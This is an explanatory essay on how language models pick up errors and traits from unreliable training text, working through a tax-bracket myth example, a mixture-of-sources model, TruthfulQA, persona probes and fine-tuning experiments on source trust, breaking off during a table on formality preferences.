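# How language models absorb errors from low-quality sources along with expert content

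## The problem: one model, many sources of unequal quality

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from its corpus, the text its developers train it on, which for a recent model runs to trillions of words and comes mostly from the web. The corpus includes textbooks and court judgments as well as advertising copy, gossip and arguments between strangers. Developers want a model to learn from the good material without absorbing the mistakes in the rest, but so far they can only partly control whether it does.

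Suppose a developer admires a commentator who writes about tax and economic policy. She is careful with figures, and economists who disagree with her still read her. The developer wants a model that knows what she knows and weighs questions roughly as well as she does, so he adds her collected posts to the corpus. He also adds several large forums where people discuss the same taxes and budgets, and these contain far more text than her posts. Some of the forum users are accountants or economists writing under pseudonyms. Many others are wrong, often about the same things. For example, they constantly claim that a pay rise can leave a worker worse off after income tax by pushing them into a higher bracket. Under an ordinary bracket system it can't, because the higher rate applies only to the income above the threshold.

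### From corpus to assistant

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, which repeats one exercise a vast number of times. The training software shows the model the beginning of a passage and has it assign a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. No step checks whether the passage is true. If a forum user wrongly writes that a raise would move him into a higher tax bracket and he would take home less, training still makes the model more likely to predict "less" there.

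Unlike the makers of the leading commercial models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the full training record of a family of open models in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two short follow-on stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training. A commentator's two million published words would make up less than a millionth of the pretraining text.

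Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model needs some version of long multiplication to continue correctly. To continue a forum thread, it needs some version of the people in the thread, including their goals, temperaments and ways of writing. Models got good at prediction early. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), people were consistently worse than fairly small models at guessing the next token in ordinary web text.

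Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows how a small base model, Ministral-3-8B-Base, responded to an instruction to list three causes of World War I. The model continued the text as though the instruction were a post on a homework-help site, producing user names, ID numbers and timestamps.

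Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case example answers written by people. Raters then compare several replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce replies that score well. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, meaning consistent patterns of knowledge, opinion and manner, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but if it is roughly right, the assistant that answers a tax question draws partly on what the model learned from the forums.

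### What a forum comment can teach

Take a comment in which a forum user says he turned down a raise because the next bracket would have cost him money. A model could learn at least three things from it:

- that people on such forums say this;
- that a raise can cut a worker's take-home pay;
- that this is how to think or talk about tax, arguing from one payslip to a general rule and jeering at anyone who asks for a source.

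A model benefits from learning that people repeat the tax-bracket myth, because an assistant that never saw it in training will be slow to spot it when a user asks whether to refuse a promotion. Some evidence suggests that exposure to bad text even helps developers suppress it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on one-billion-parameter models trained on mixtures with different amounts of toxic text. Models that saw more of it represented toxicity more separately from other concepts. The paper argues that post-training can then suppress toxicity more effectively, so the finished model produces less toxic output. Error is a harder case than toxicity, though, because the bracket myth reads like any other sentence about tax and is harder to recognize than an insult.

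The problem arises when the model internalises the claim, which means treating it as true when answering related questions later. Training on the forum page alone doesn't determine whether this happens. A model that represents the myth as a common opinion and a model that represents it as a fact will both predict "less" on that page, so training will reward them equally. Their predictions will differ only when the question is asked outside a forum context.

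Models can also pick up behaviour from text that contains no examples of an assistant replying to anyone. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained Claude on machine-written documents about its constitution, the company's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Although these texts resembled ordinary pretraining documents, Claude behaved better in tests, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers were trying to improve the model, and their result doesn't establish that careless forum arguments produce a careless assistant. But if plain documents can change behaviour as well as knowledge, it is reasonable to worry that they might.

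### Good sources and true claims

The developer can't determine which claims are true by labeling the commentator "reliable" and the forums "unreliable", because a source's reliability is an average over everything it publishes. The commentator sometimes misreads a table, and sometimes a pseudonymous accountant on a forum corrects her in a thread she never sees.

Newspapers are good sources by most definitions, but they also publish errors that they later have to correct. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) used articles from Nikkei, the Japanese business daily, to study the mistakes professionals make and to test whether models can find them from the text alone. Given six worked examples, GPT-5.4 caught 46.1% of the sentences that contained an error, and only 41.7% of the sentences it flagged actually contained one. Stronger models have come out since,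 and a model with a search engine would presumably do better. Still, errors in competent prose are evidently hard to detect just by reading it.

Forums hold a good deal of expert knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues picked out subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) on academic subjects, had the model GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and replies as multiple-choice questions, and used these questions for half of a 10-billion-token training run. The resulting model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, than one trained for the same length on web pages alone. Some of that gain may come from practice with the multiple-choice format, or from knowledge that GPT-4o mini added in the rewriting, so the result only suggests that the threads themselves helped. The team made the dataset 5.9% of the mix for the training stage after pretraining.

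Even the labels for sources are coarse. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by the format of each page. Product pages, site listings and the like make up most of what this selection leaves out:

| Format | Share of corpus (%) |
|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 |
| News articles | 9.0 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 |
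| Essays and other nonfiction by professional writers | 6.6 |
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 |

The commentator's posts would probably be classified under personal blogs, along with every other blogger's. None of the categories measures accuracy. A knowledge article must have a neutral style and come from a moderated platform or reputable publisher. Nobody could vet the corpus site by site either, since it includes some 14.7 million web domains with no more than a thousand documents each. Popularity is a poor substitute for vetting, since *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) counts 15 misinformation sites among the web's 10,000 most popular. Developers filter their corpora, but a filter typically scores how closely a page resembles text they already like. For Olmo 3, that text included explanations by Reddit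 users.

The developer wants the model to learn the commentator's judgement as well as her claims, including which of two studies to lean on and when the data are too thin to support a view. Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement in its models to giving them strict rules, and they accept that this means losing some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". The loss of evaluability is the main difficulty here. Researchers can count wrong answers about tax brackets, so experiments on unreliable sources tend to use claims of that kind. It is much harder to measure whether a model has picked up the commentator's judgement or some average of the judgement on forums, because no answer key exists for questions such as whether this was the year to run a deficit.

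### Two ways for training to go wrong

One failure is that the model absorbs errors from poor sources. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) traces some false output to misconceptions in the training data, which models can amplify because they mimic patterns in that data. In the example, the assistant then repeats the bracket myth or, worse, advises someone to refuse a raise. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) puts false claims into training data and tracks their effect on a model's factual answers and on the decisions that depend on those answers.

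Many wrong answers have other causes. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts a model's errors according to whether its corpus contained the correct fact, an incorrect or out-of-context version of it, or neither. Both versions can lie behind a single error, as when a corpus holds accurate news reports of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place it in Kenya. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary pretraining would produce errors even from a flawless corpus. Birthdays, for instance, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They add that a real corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", which may push the rate higher. So a false statement about tax doesn't by itself show that the model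 learned it from forums. To establish that, a researcher has to trace the claim back to its source, or deliberately plant it in the training data and measure the effect.

The other failure is that the model absorbs unwanted traits from sources the developer chose. Suppose the developer drops the forums and trains the model further on the commentator's posts alone. The developer wants her grasp of tax policy, but the same posts also contain sarcasm about her opponents and forecasts more confident than her record supports. Marks and colleagues suggest predicting the outcome by asking what sort of character would write the training text, and expecting the assistant to shift towards that character. The shift can reach well beyond the subject of the text. In one case they cite, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states. Askell and Carlsmith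 likewise write that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. Removing the forums doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, since there would be less text from other writers to dilute the commentator's quirks.

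## What next-word prediction rewards when sources disagree

Suppose a corpus contains a hundred passages that open with the same question, whether a raise can leave a worker with less money after income tax. In thirty of them the next word is "no", which is right, and in seventy it is "yes". The score that pretraining brings down is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over the passages. If the model gives "no" a probability of p and "yes" the rest, its average score is

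−0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p)

If 30% of passages give the right answer and the rest give the same wrong one, a model's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it assigns the right answer a probability of 30%. Putting 99% on the right answer would give a loss of 3.23, more than five times as high, and putting 99% on the majority's answer would also increase the loss. When nothing in the text distinguishes the passages, the best prediction matches how often people give each answer.

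The passages usually contain cues that distinguish them. Forum threads have usernames and slang, and the commentator's posts have long sentences and links to statistical tables. A model that learns these differences can predict "no" in her posts and "yes" in the threads, and will score better than one that predicts 30% everywhere.

### A mixture of sources

A simple formula describes the result:

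P(answer | question) = Σₛ P(s | question) × P(answer | question, s)

Here s is a source, and the sum runs over all the sources in the corpus. The first factor is the source's weight, which is how likely a passage like this one is to come from that source. The second is how often the source gives that answer. "Question" means all the text the model is given, including the wording and anything that came before. A source has a large weight if it supplies a lot of text or if the question reads like something that would appear in it.

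As an invented example, suppose the commentator has a weight of 0.01 and the forums have the remaining 0.99. She answers the bracket question correctly 90% of the time, and the forums do so 30% of the time. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.306, which is 0.6 percentage points higher than the forums alone would produce.

Suppose the developer finds a way to shift the weights towards her. Evidence about a source multiplies its odds. If a phrase is a hundred times as common in her posts as in the forums, seeing it raises her odds from 1:99 to 100:99, which is a weight of about one half. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.60. If the odds rise 10,000-fold, her weight is 0.99 and the probability is 0.89. No choice of weights can raise it above 0.90, because she is right only 90% of the time.

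On another question the forums may be the better source. How an employer should tax someone who changes jobs in the middle of the year is routine for the accountants who post there, and the commentator has never run a payroll. Say she is right 20% of the time and the forums 60%. The same shifts now do harm:

| Commentator's odds | Her weight | Right answer, bracket question | Right answer, payroll question |
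|---|---|---|---|
| As in the corpus | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Raised 100-fold | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Raised 10,000-fold | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

A developer who could weight the sources separately for each question would do better than with either source alone. But that requires knowing which source is right on each question, which would make the sources mostly unnecessary.

The formula leaves out a good deal. It gives each source a separate weight, but a language model has one set of parameters, so whatever it learns from the forums can change what it writes in the commentator's style. The formula also doesn't account for calculation. A model that has learned how brackets work from a tax office's examples could in principle calculate the take-home pay, whatever people say about it. Nor does the formula describe how a model would come to give a source less weight after training on its mistakes,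 or how far post-training can change the weights. The fine-tuning experiments in the next section address the first question, and a later section covers the second.

The formula also omits how a chatbot turns probabilities into one reply, which matters for the experiments below. If the chatbot picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, a right answer at 0.306 appears about three times in ten. If it always gives the most probable answer, the result depends on how the other 0.694 is divided. The chatbot will always be wrong if one wrong answer holds all of it, but always right if ten wrong answers share it equally, at about 0.07 each.

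### Popular misconceptions and TruthfulQA

If models answer in roughly this way, a model that predicts text better should also repeat popular mistakes more faithfully. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to proverbs. They were looking for imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that are highly probable given the training text. Other errors arise because a model has learned too little. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 (the answer is 152,643), an error it had not learned from any web page. Larger models should make fewer errors of this kind but more imitative falsehoods.

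TruthfulQA reports that the best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. In one family, the biggest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

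The 58% overstates how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues tested a first batch of questions on GPT-3, dropped those it consistently got right, and used that experience to write the rest. GPT-3 may therefore have gotten some questions wrong because of their phrasing. But when they asked questions that had the same syntax but did not involve a misconception, larger models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the misconceptions caused most of the errors.

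These results are now out of date. *New, Improved Multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) tested newer models by having them choose between one true and one false answer to each question. The strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, although the open models lagged behind. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it would be surprising if they still got a question about broken mirrors wrong.

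Some of the improvement came from post-training, since base models did much worse than chat models of the same general ability. But Lin, Chua and Evans report that even base models now seem to get more truthful as they grow. This doesn't fit well with the simplest reading of the mixture account, in which a larger model would match the popular errors more closely. One possible explanation is that a larger model infers more from the question. A page that asks in a full sentence whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis usually goes on to explain that it doesn't, so the question is evidence that the writer is debunking the claim. The formula allows for this, because its weights depend on the question. But it would also have allowed for the opposite result, so unless someone fixes the weights in advance, it is better at organising results than at predicting them.

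High scores on TruthfulQA may also overstate how truthful a model is. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence of contamination, meaning that the test's questions and answers are in training data. A model could then do well on the myths in the test and still repeat a less famous one about payroll.

The wording of some answers also reveals whether they are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that judges an answer without its question, using six surface features such as length and number of negations. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Most of the signal came from negation. For example, the word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones. They point out on their project page that 68.9% is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a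 public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026. The comparison is loose because those models could see the questions. The leaderboard also doesn't show how well the best current models do, since an eight-billion-parameter model topped it in May.

### Grouping writers into personas

No model is trained on text from every careful writer on every subject. For the weights to be of much use, the model has to recognise that a passage comes from the sort of writer who gets things right, and carry that over to topics where it has never seen the writer before. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation of how this could happen. It treats web text as the output of many agents, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, each with its own beliefs and style. Agents that tend to be truthful share features, perhaps a formal manner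 or agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to group them acquires a truthful persona. Given new text, it infers which persona is writing and continues accordingly.

To look for signs of this, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a small assistant released by Stanford researchers in 2023. They recorded the model's internal activations as it processed each question, then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations alone whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score was about 65%, which is better than guessing but well short of reliable. F1 combines the share of truthful answers the probe finds with the share of its "truthful" predictions that are correct. The score rose as the model processed more of the question, and it stayed above chance in five of the six largest topic categories, so the probe wasn't just learning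 which topics Alpaca was bad at.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. None of the training facts should have helped with the test questions, but the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% when the researchers judged the answers. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the automated figure to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions, as a control, brought no improvement. Training on 20% of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as training on 80%, as one would expect if the training was selecting a persona that already existed instead of teaching new facts.

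Part of this may be because the model learned to contradict the premise of whatever it was asked. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, and the later audit by Namjoo and colleagues shows how much an answer's style reveals about whether it is correct. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than ten points on each figure, while untruthful fine-tuning clearly lowered it, to 31%. The fine-tuning results are therefore better evidence that a model can generalise untruthfulness than truthfulness.

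Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of several small models, using TruthfulQA's true and false answers as examples. They then wrote new pairs in which the false answer contained negations and hedges and the true one was a short, flat assertion. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 27% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. After they removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most clearly gave away the answer and retrained the classifier, it was right in 45%. Classifiers built on other models did better, but several of them evidently relied largely on whether an answer sounded like a correction.

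The persona hypothesis also says that the grouping works only if truthful writers resemble one another. Nobody can rearrange the web to test this, so Joshi and colleagues built a small corpus of arithmetic equations. Each invented operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. Each line of the corpus named an agent and gave an equation by that agent. In one version, two agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another version, each agent was truthful about a different, non-overlapping set of operators and untruthful about the rest, so no group of agents was truthful in general.

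Researchers trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch on each version of the corpus. Probes for truthfulness generalized better to operators they hadn't been trained on when the corpus contained a truthful group. The researchers also left all equations with one operator out of the training data for certain agents. With a truthful group in the corpus, the model predicted that a reliable agent would use the missing operator truthfully and an unreliable one would misuse it. Without the group, the model had no consistent pattern to follow. It predicted that even the most truthful agent would get the operator wrong, because the most similar agent in the training data did.

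The model also seemed to compute both the true and false answers before giving one. Just before it produced a result, probes could recover the true answer in at least 92% of cases and the false one in at least 79%, whichever kind of agent the equation belonged to. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did far worse. If large models work the same way, making an assistant more truthful may only require changing which answer it outputs.

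The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so truth itself didn't help these models. They learned which agents agree with each other. A group of agents who share the same false beliefs would be just as easy to learn, and the forum users who repeat the bracket myth may well be one. Every equation in the experiment came with its agent's name, whereas a model trained on the web has to infer the author from the prose. It will probably group the pseudonymous accountant who types without capitals with the other forum users, and it may group a crank who uses good footnotes with the commentator.

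### Scattered errors and shared ones

In the persona experiments, the model could use the agent's name to predict which answer would follow. Without such a cue, the nature of the errors might still matter. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each paired with one correct and one incorrect solution in the same format, and measured which solution the models favoured.

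The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each worked step by step. In one condition the errors are random. A line that should read 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11, and the next problem has a different kind of error. In the other condition the errors are coherent, because every problem of a given type is worked using the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Coherent errors are much closer to the tax bracket myth, which forum users repeat in the same form and apply to every salary.

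Measuring the preference is harder than it looks. The usual method compares the right solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model finds the right one more probable. Suppose, though, that a wrong solution can take ten equally common forms. A model that only copies frequencies gives the right solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the right solution wins every comparison, and the model has no preference at all. Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and calculates

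share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

Each problem appears once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure no matter how many forms the errors can take, so a score reliably above 50% shows a real preference for the right solution.

| Parameters | Random errors: right solution wins against one wrong one (% of pairs) | Random errors: share of right solution (%) | Coherent errors: share of right solution (%) |
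|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right solution when compared with random errors, which is a real but modest advantage. The pairwise method would have exaggerated this advantage about fourfold. In a second corpus, where the right and wrong solutions belong to different problems, the share was 59.4% at the same model size.

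The smaller models' low figures don't show that they preferred mistakes, because small models also assign probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained the smallest size on a related corpus without any errors, where the share should be 100%, the share was 64.1%, while the largest size reached 99.7%. The small models' results on this corpus therefore don't show whether they prefer correct solutions or mistakes. On the second corpus, the preference for correct solutions already appears at 12 million parameters.

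When the errors were coherent, models of every size showed no preference for the right solution, even though their training data included the right solution to every problem. They rated the right solution more probable slightly less than 50% of the time because the false rules produce slightly shorter solutions, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

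Real text gave a similar result. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced the names in half of the training text consistently, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models assigned the true paragraph a higher probability in 46% to 49% of test pairs, so they showed no sign of filtering out the swaps. A version with random replacements had too many possible wrong paragraphs to measure properly.

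The gap was wider when the models wrote out solutions, taking the most probable character at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. Even the smallest models showed a gap of ten points. This gap can arise without any preference for the truth, because when the wrong solutions split their half of the probability, the right one can be the most probable without becoming any more probable than before.

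#### How much frequency matters

Krestnikov also varied the proportions of right and wrong solutions, which were equal in the results described so far. When the errors were coherent, the smallest model favored the more common kind of solution. It assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer can therefore make a majority view on a forum look closer to unanimous than it is.

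Random errors had to be much more numerous to do comparable damage. With four random errors for every right solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the right one a 20% share, but models with 86 million parameters gave it 36%. The right solution did worse than with the even split, but it still ranked above a sampled wrong one in 76% of pairs.

#### Errors a model can predict

Random and coherent errors differ in several ways, so Krestnikov ran a further experiment to isolate one difference, using larger models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Every problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions, and Krestnikov always counted all of them in the share. The experiment varied the method for choosing which one appeared in the corpus.

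When the errors in the corpus were chosen at random, the right solution's share was about 55% to 57%. In another version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error through a fixed table of ten offsets. A model can learn that pattern, and the share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 50%. A fixed rule too complicated for the models to learn gave about the same result as choosing errors at random. These results suggest that the right solution's share depends mainly on whether the model can predict the error from the problem.

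In the 474-million-parameter models, the right solution still held about 65% of the probability when compared with the printed wrong solution alone, so the results don't show that the models came to prefer the predictable error. The right solution's share falls below 50% only when the other possible wrong solutions are included. The models may have been less sure of the right answer, and the saved results aren't enough to distinguish that from a shift towards the false system. The corpora also contained different problems from the same generator, so one may have been harder to learn than another.

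The finding that models don't filter out coherent errors has one exception. In a different set of problems, the false rule added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The error was completely consistent, yet models assigned the right solution 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Perhaps an error confined to one step is easier to reject than one that runs through the whole method, but nobody has tested this.

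#### The compression idea

The paper's experiments did not confirm the idea in its title. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. Correct mathematics is compact because a few rules cover every problem, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. A false rule, though, is about as compact as a true one. If training favours whatever compresses best, models should prefer the truth to random errors but have no preference between the truth and a coherent error. The experiments broadly matched this prediction.

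The idea also implies that a model should reject a false system more strongly the more complicated the system is. An early version of the paper reported this effect. When the corpus drew its errors from two false rules instead of one, the right solution won 79% of pairs, up from 47%. But its share of the probability stayed at 48%, and with ten rules it fell to 39%. The win rate rose only because the wrong solutions split their probability. In a second experiment, a single false rule stored from 1 to 64 constants, and again the right solution's share didn't rise once all the possible wrong solutions were counted.

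Krestnikov has withdrawn the first version's claims that complexity determines how strongly a model rejects an error, that coherent errors push the right answer below chance, and that models of every size prefer the truth. Compression is still a possible interpretation, but no experiment in the paper measures it directly. The withdrawals make the remaining results easier to believe, because measuring the share exposed the earlier mistakes.

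### From equations to forums

Forum users make both kinds of error. When calculating the tax on a £52,000 salary, one user drops a digit and another uses last year's threshold, so their wrong answers differ. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.306, as in the worked example, and the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten figures, with about 0.07 each. A model that gives its most probable answer is then right, even though most of the people it learned from were wrong. If the small preference that Krestnikov found carries over to ordinary text, it would help a little more. The errors cancel only partly, because a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still be wrong most of the time.

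Everyone who believes the bracket myth gives the same wrong answer for the same reason, so the whole 0.694 goes to "yes, you can end up with less" and outweighs the right answer. Adding more forums of the same kind wouldn't help, since their users would make the same mistake. If forum text behaves like the text in the main experiments, correct explanations would have to be more common than the myth, not just equally common, unless something else led the model to favour them.

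A model can learn predictable bias just as it can learn shared errors. If a forum's users overstate the deficit whenever the party they dislike is in office, a model can learn when to expect the exaggeration. The commentator's occasional misreading of a table will mostly cancel out, but if she always forgets to adjust for inflation, the model can learn that as easily as it learns her good habits.

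It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial models. Krestnikov's largest models had about three billion parameters and were trained almost entirely on mathematics, and the paper makes no claims about production systems. The right and wrong solutions had the same format and no indication of who wrote them, whereas real text is full of clues about its source. Mathematics may also have made the truth unusually easy to favour, because one correct rule covered thousands of problems. Many facts about tax, such as this year's threshold, don't follow from a rule. Ordinary language also complicates the counting, because a true answer can be worded in as many ways as a false one.

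Real corpora also contain text that contradicts a shared mistake indirectly. Payslips, tax-office examples and salary calculators contradict the bracket myth even if they never mention it. One of Krestnikov's side experiments hints that this could matter. When the corpus tied the coherently wrong problems to checks in other areas of mathematics, the right solution won 60.5% of pairs at 86 million parameters, compared with 51.4% without the checks. This comparison used the pairwise method, which proved misleading elsewhere in the paper, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with the share.

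## Fine-tuning experiments on whether models discount unreliable sources

Krestnikov's right and wrong solutions looked alike, so the text contained no cue to which were right. A forum thread about tax looks different from the commentator's posts. A model might learn that one kind of text tends to be right, and then absorb less of what the other kind claims. Three groups have looked for this effect by fine-tuning pretrained models on planted claims and varying the source cues around them. Two found it, and the third found almost no effect, even when each document appeared below a notice that it was false.

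### Learning which tag to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people. In most of the questions, they replaced the person's name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". A typical question is what xyz did, and its answer is "Queen". Separate one-line documents, which they call definitions, identify the person behind an alias. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means xyz is Cleopatra.

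Each definition begins with a tag that stands in for a source. The two main tags are random six-character strings, so the model can't have learned their meaning in pretraining. Definitions with the reliable tag always name the right person, and those with the unreliable tag always name the wrong one. For example, an unreliable definition might identify abc as Socrates, while the answers about abc describe someone who lived in the UK. No document contains both a definition and a question, so the model can learn which tag is reliable only by connecting separate documents.

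Training had two stages. In the first, the model trained on both kinds of definition, along with questions and answers about the same aliases, so it could learn how the tags differed. In the second, it trained only on definitions, with new aliases for new people. The researchers then asked six questions about each new alias, such as the person's occupation, nationality and date of birth. This time they scored the answers as if every definition were true, whichever tag it had. They ran the procedure 20 times, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people.

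The model answered more questions correctly about aliases that had come with the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came from how much it used them when answering. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later documents without anyone designing it to. They describe the difference as small but significant.

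The effect also appeared in three other model families, in small models trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and in an image-recognition network. Among Pythia models, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size. But on questions that asked directly for the name behind an alias, it appeared only when the name came last in the definition, probably because language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

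#### Partial trust and misplaced trust

In the first stage, the model partly absorbed the false definitions marked with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted every one of them. It did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition. Real forums are often right, so a model has far less reason to disregard them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested less dependable tags. When each tag came with true and false definitions equally often, the model treated the tags alike. In another test, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model then absorbed the few false definitions with the reliable tag more than the few true ones with the unreliable tag, although it had seen answers that showed which were true. If models treat the commentator in the same way, they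 will absorb her occasional misreading of a table more than the correction from the accountant on the forum.

On the direct question "What is the name of xyz?", the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider than on the ordinary questions. Unexpectedly, a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage, did better than the reliable one. The researchers don't know why. When they merged the two stages into a single training run, the reliable tag did best. Perhaps the first stage mainly teaches a model which sources to distrust, so it has no reason to distrust a new one, but no experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

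#### Two possible mechanisms

Each document that a model trains on produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would make the document easier to predict. Sometimes the changes that help with a definition also help with questions about the defined alias, so the two gradients point in similar directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns these gradients for the reliable tag, so that learning a new definition with that tag also improves the model's answers. If the gradients were aligned for the unreliable tag too, learning a definition with that tag would make the answers worse.

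The researchers checked this by computing gradients for new people before the model had trained on them. Gradients from definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with gradients from the questions about the same people. Theoretical work had shown that training on small random batches of documents favours aligned gradients, and that larger batches weaken this tendency. In the experiments, larger batches shrank the effect, and it almost disappeared when every batch contained the whole dataset. But large batches also made the models worse at everything else, so this test is largely inconclusive.

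The other proposal is that the model may store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. If so, its activations while answering might show which tag had introduced the alias. Probes could identify the tag when the alias came before it in the definition, but failed with the standard order, even though that order shows the effect just as well. The effect therefore probably doesn't come from the model checking the tag when it answers. The model could still fail to retrieve unreliable definitions because it never accesses the place where they are stored.

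### A preference for formal text

Web pages don't carry tags of this kind, but they differ in style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether pretrained models already prefer some styles to others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. They presented one biography in five texts of one style and the other in five texts of another style. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on all the texts, they compared pairs of short, plain statements and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to each version. A model with no preference would score 50%.

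| Preferred style and its rival | All five details (%) | Birth date (%) | Employer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 52.5 |
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 55.0 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 54.3 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| Correct spelling over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 54.0 |

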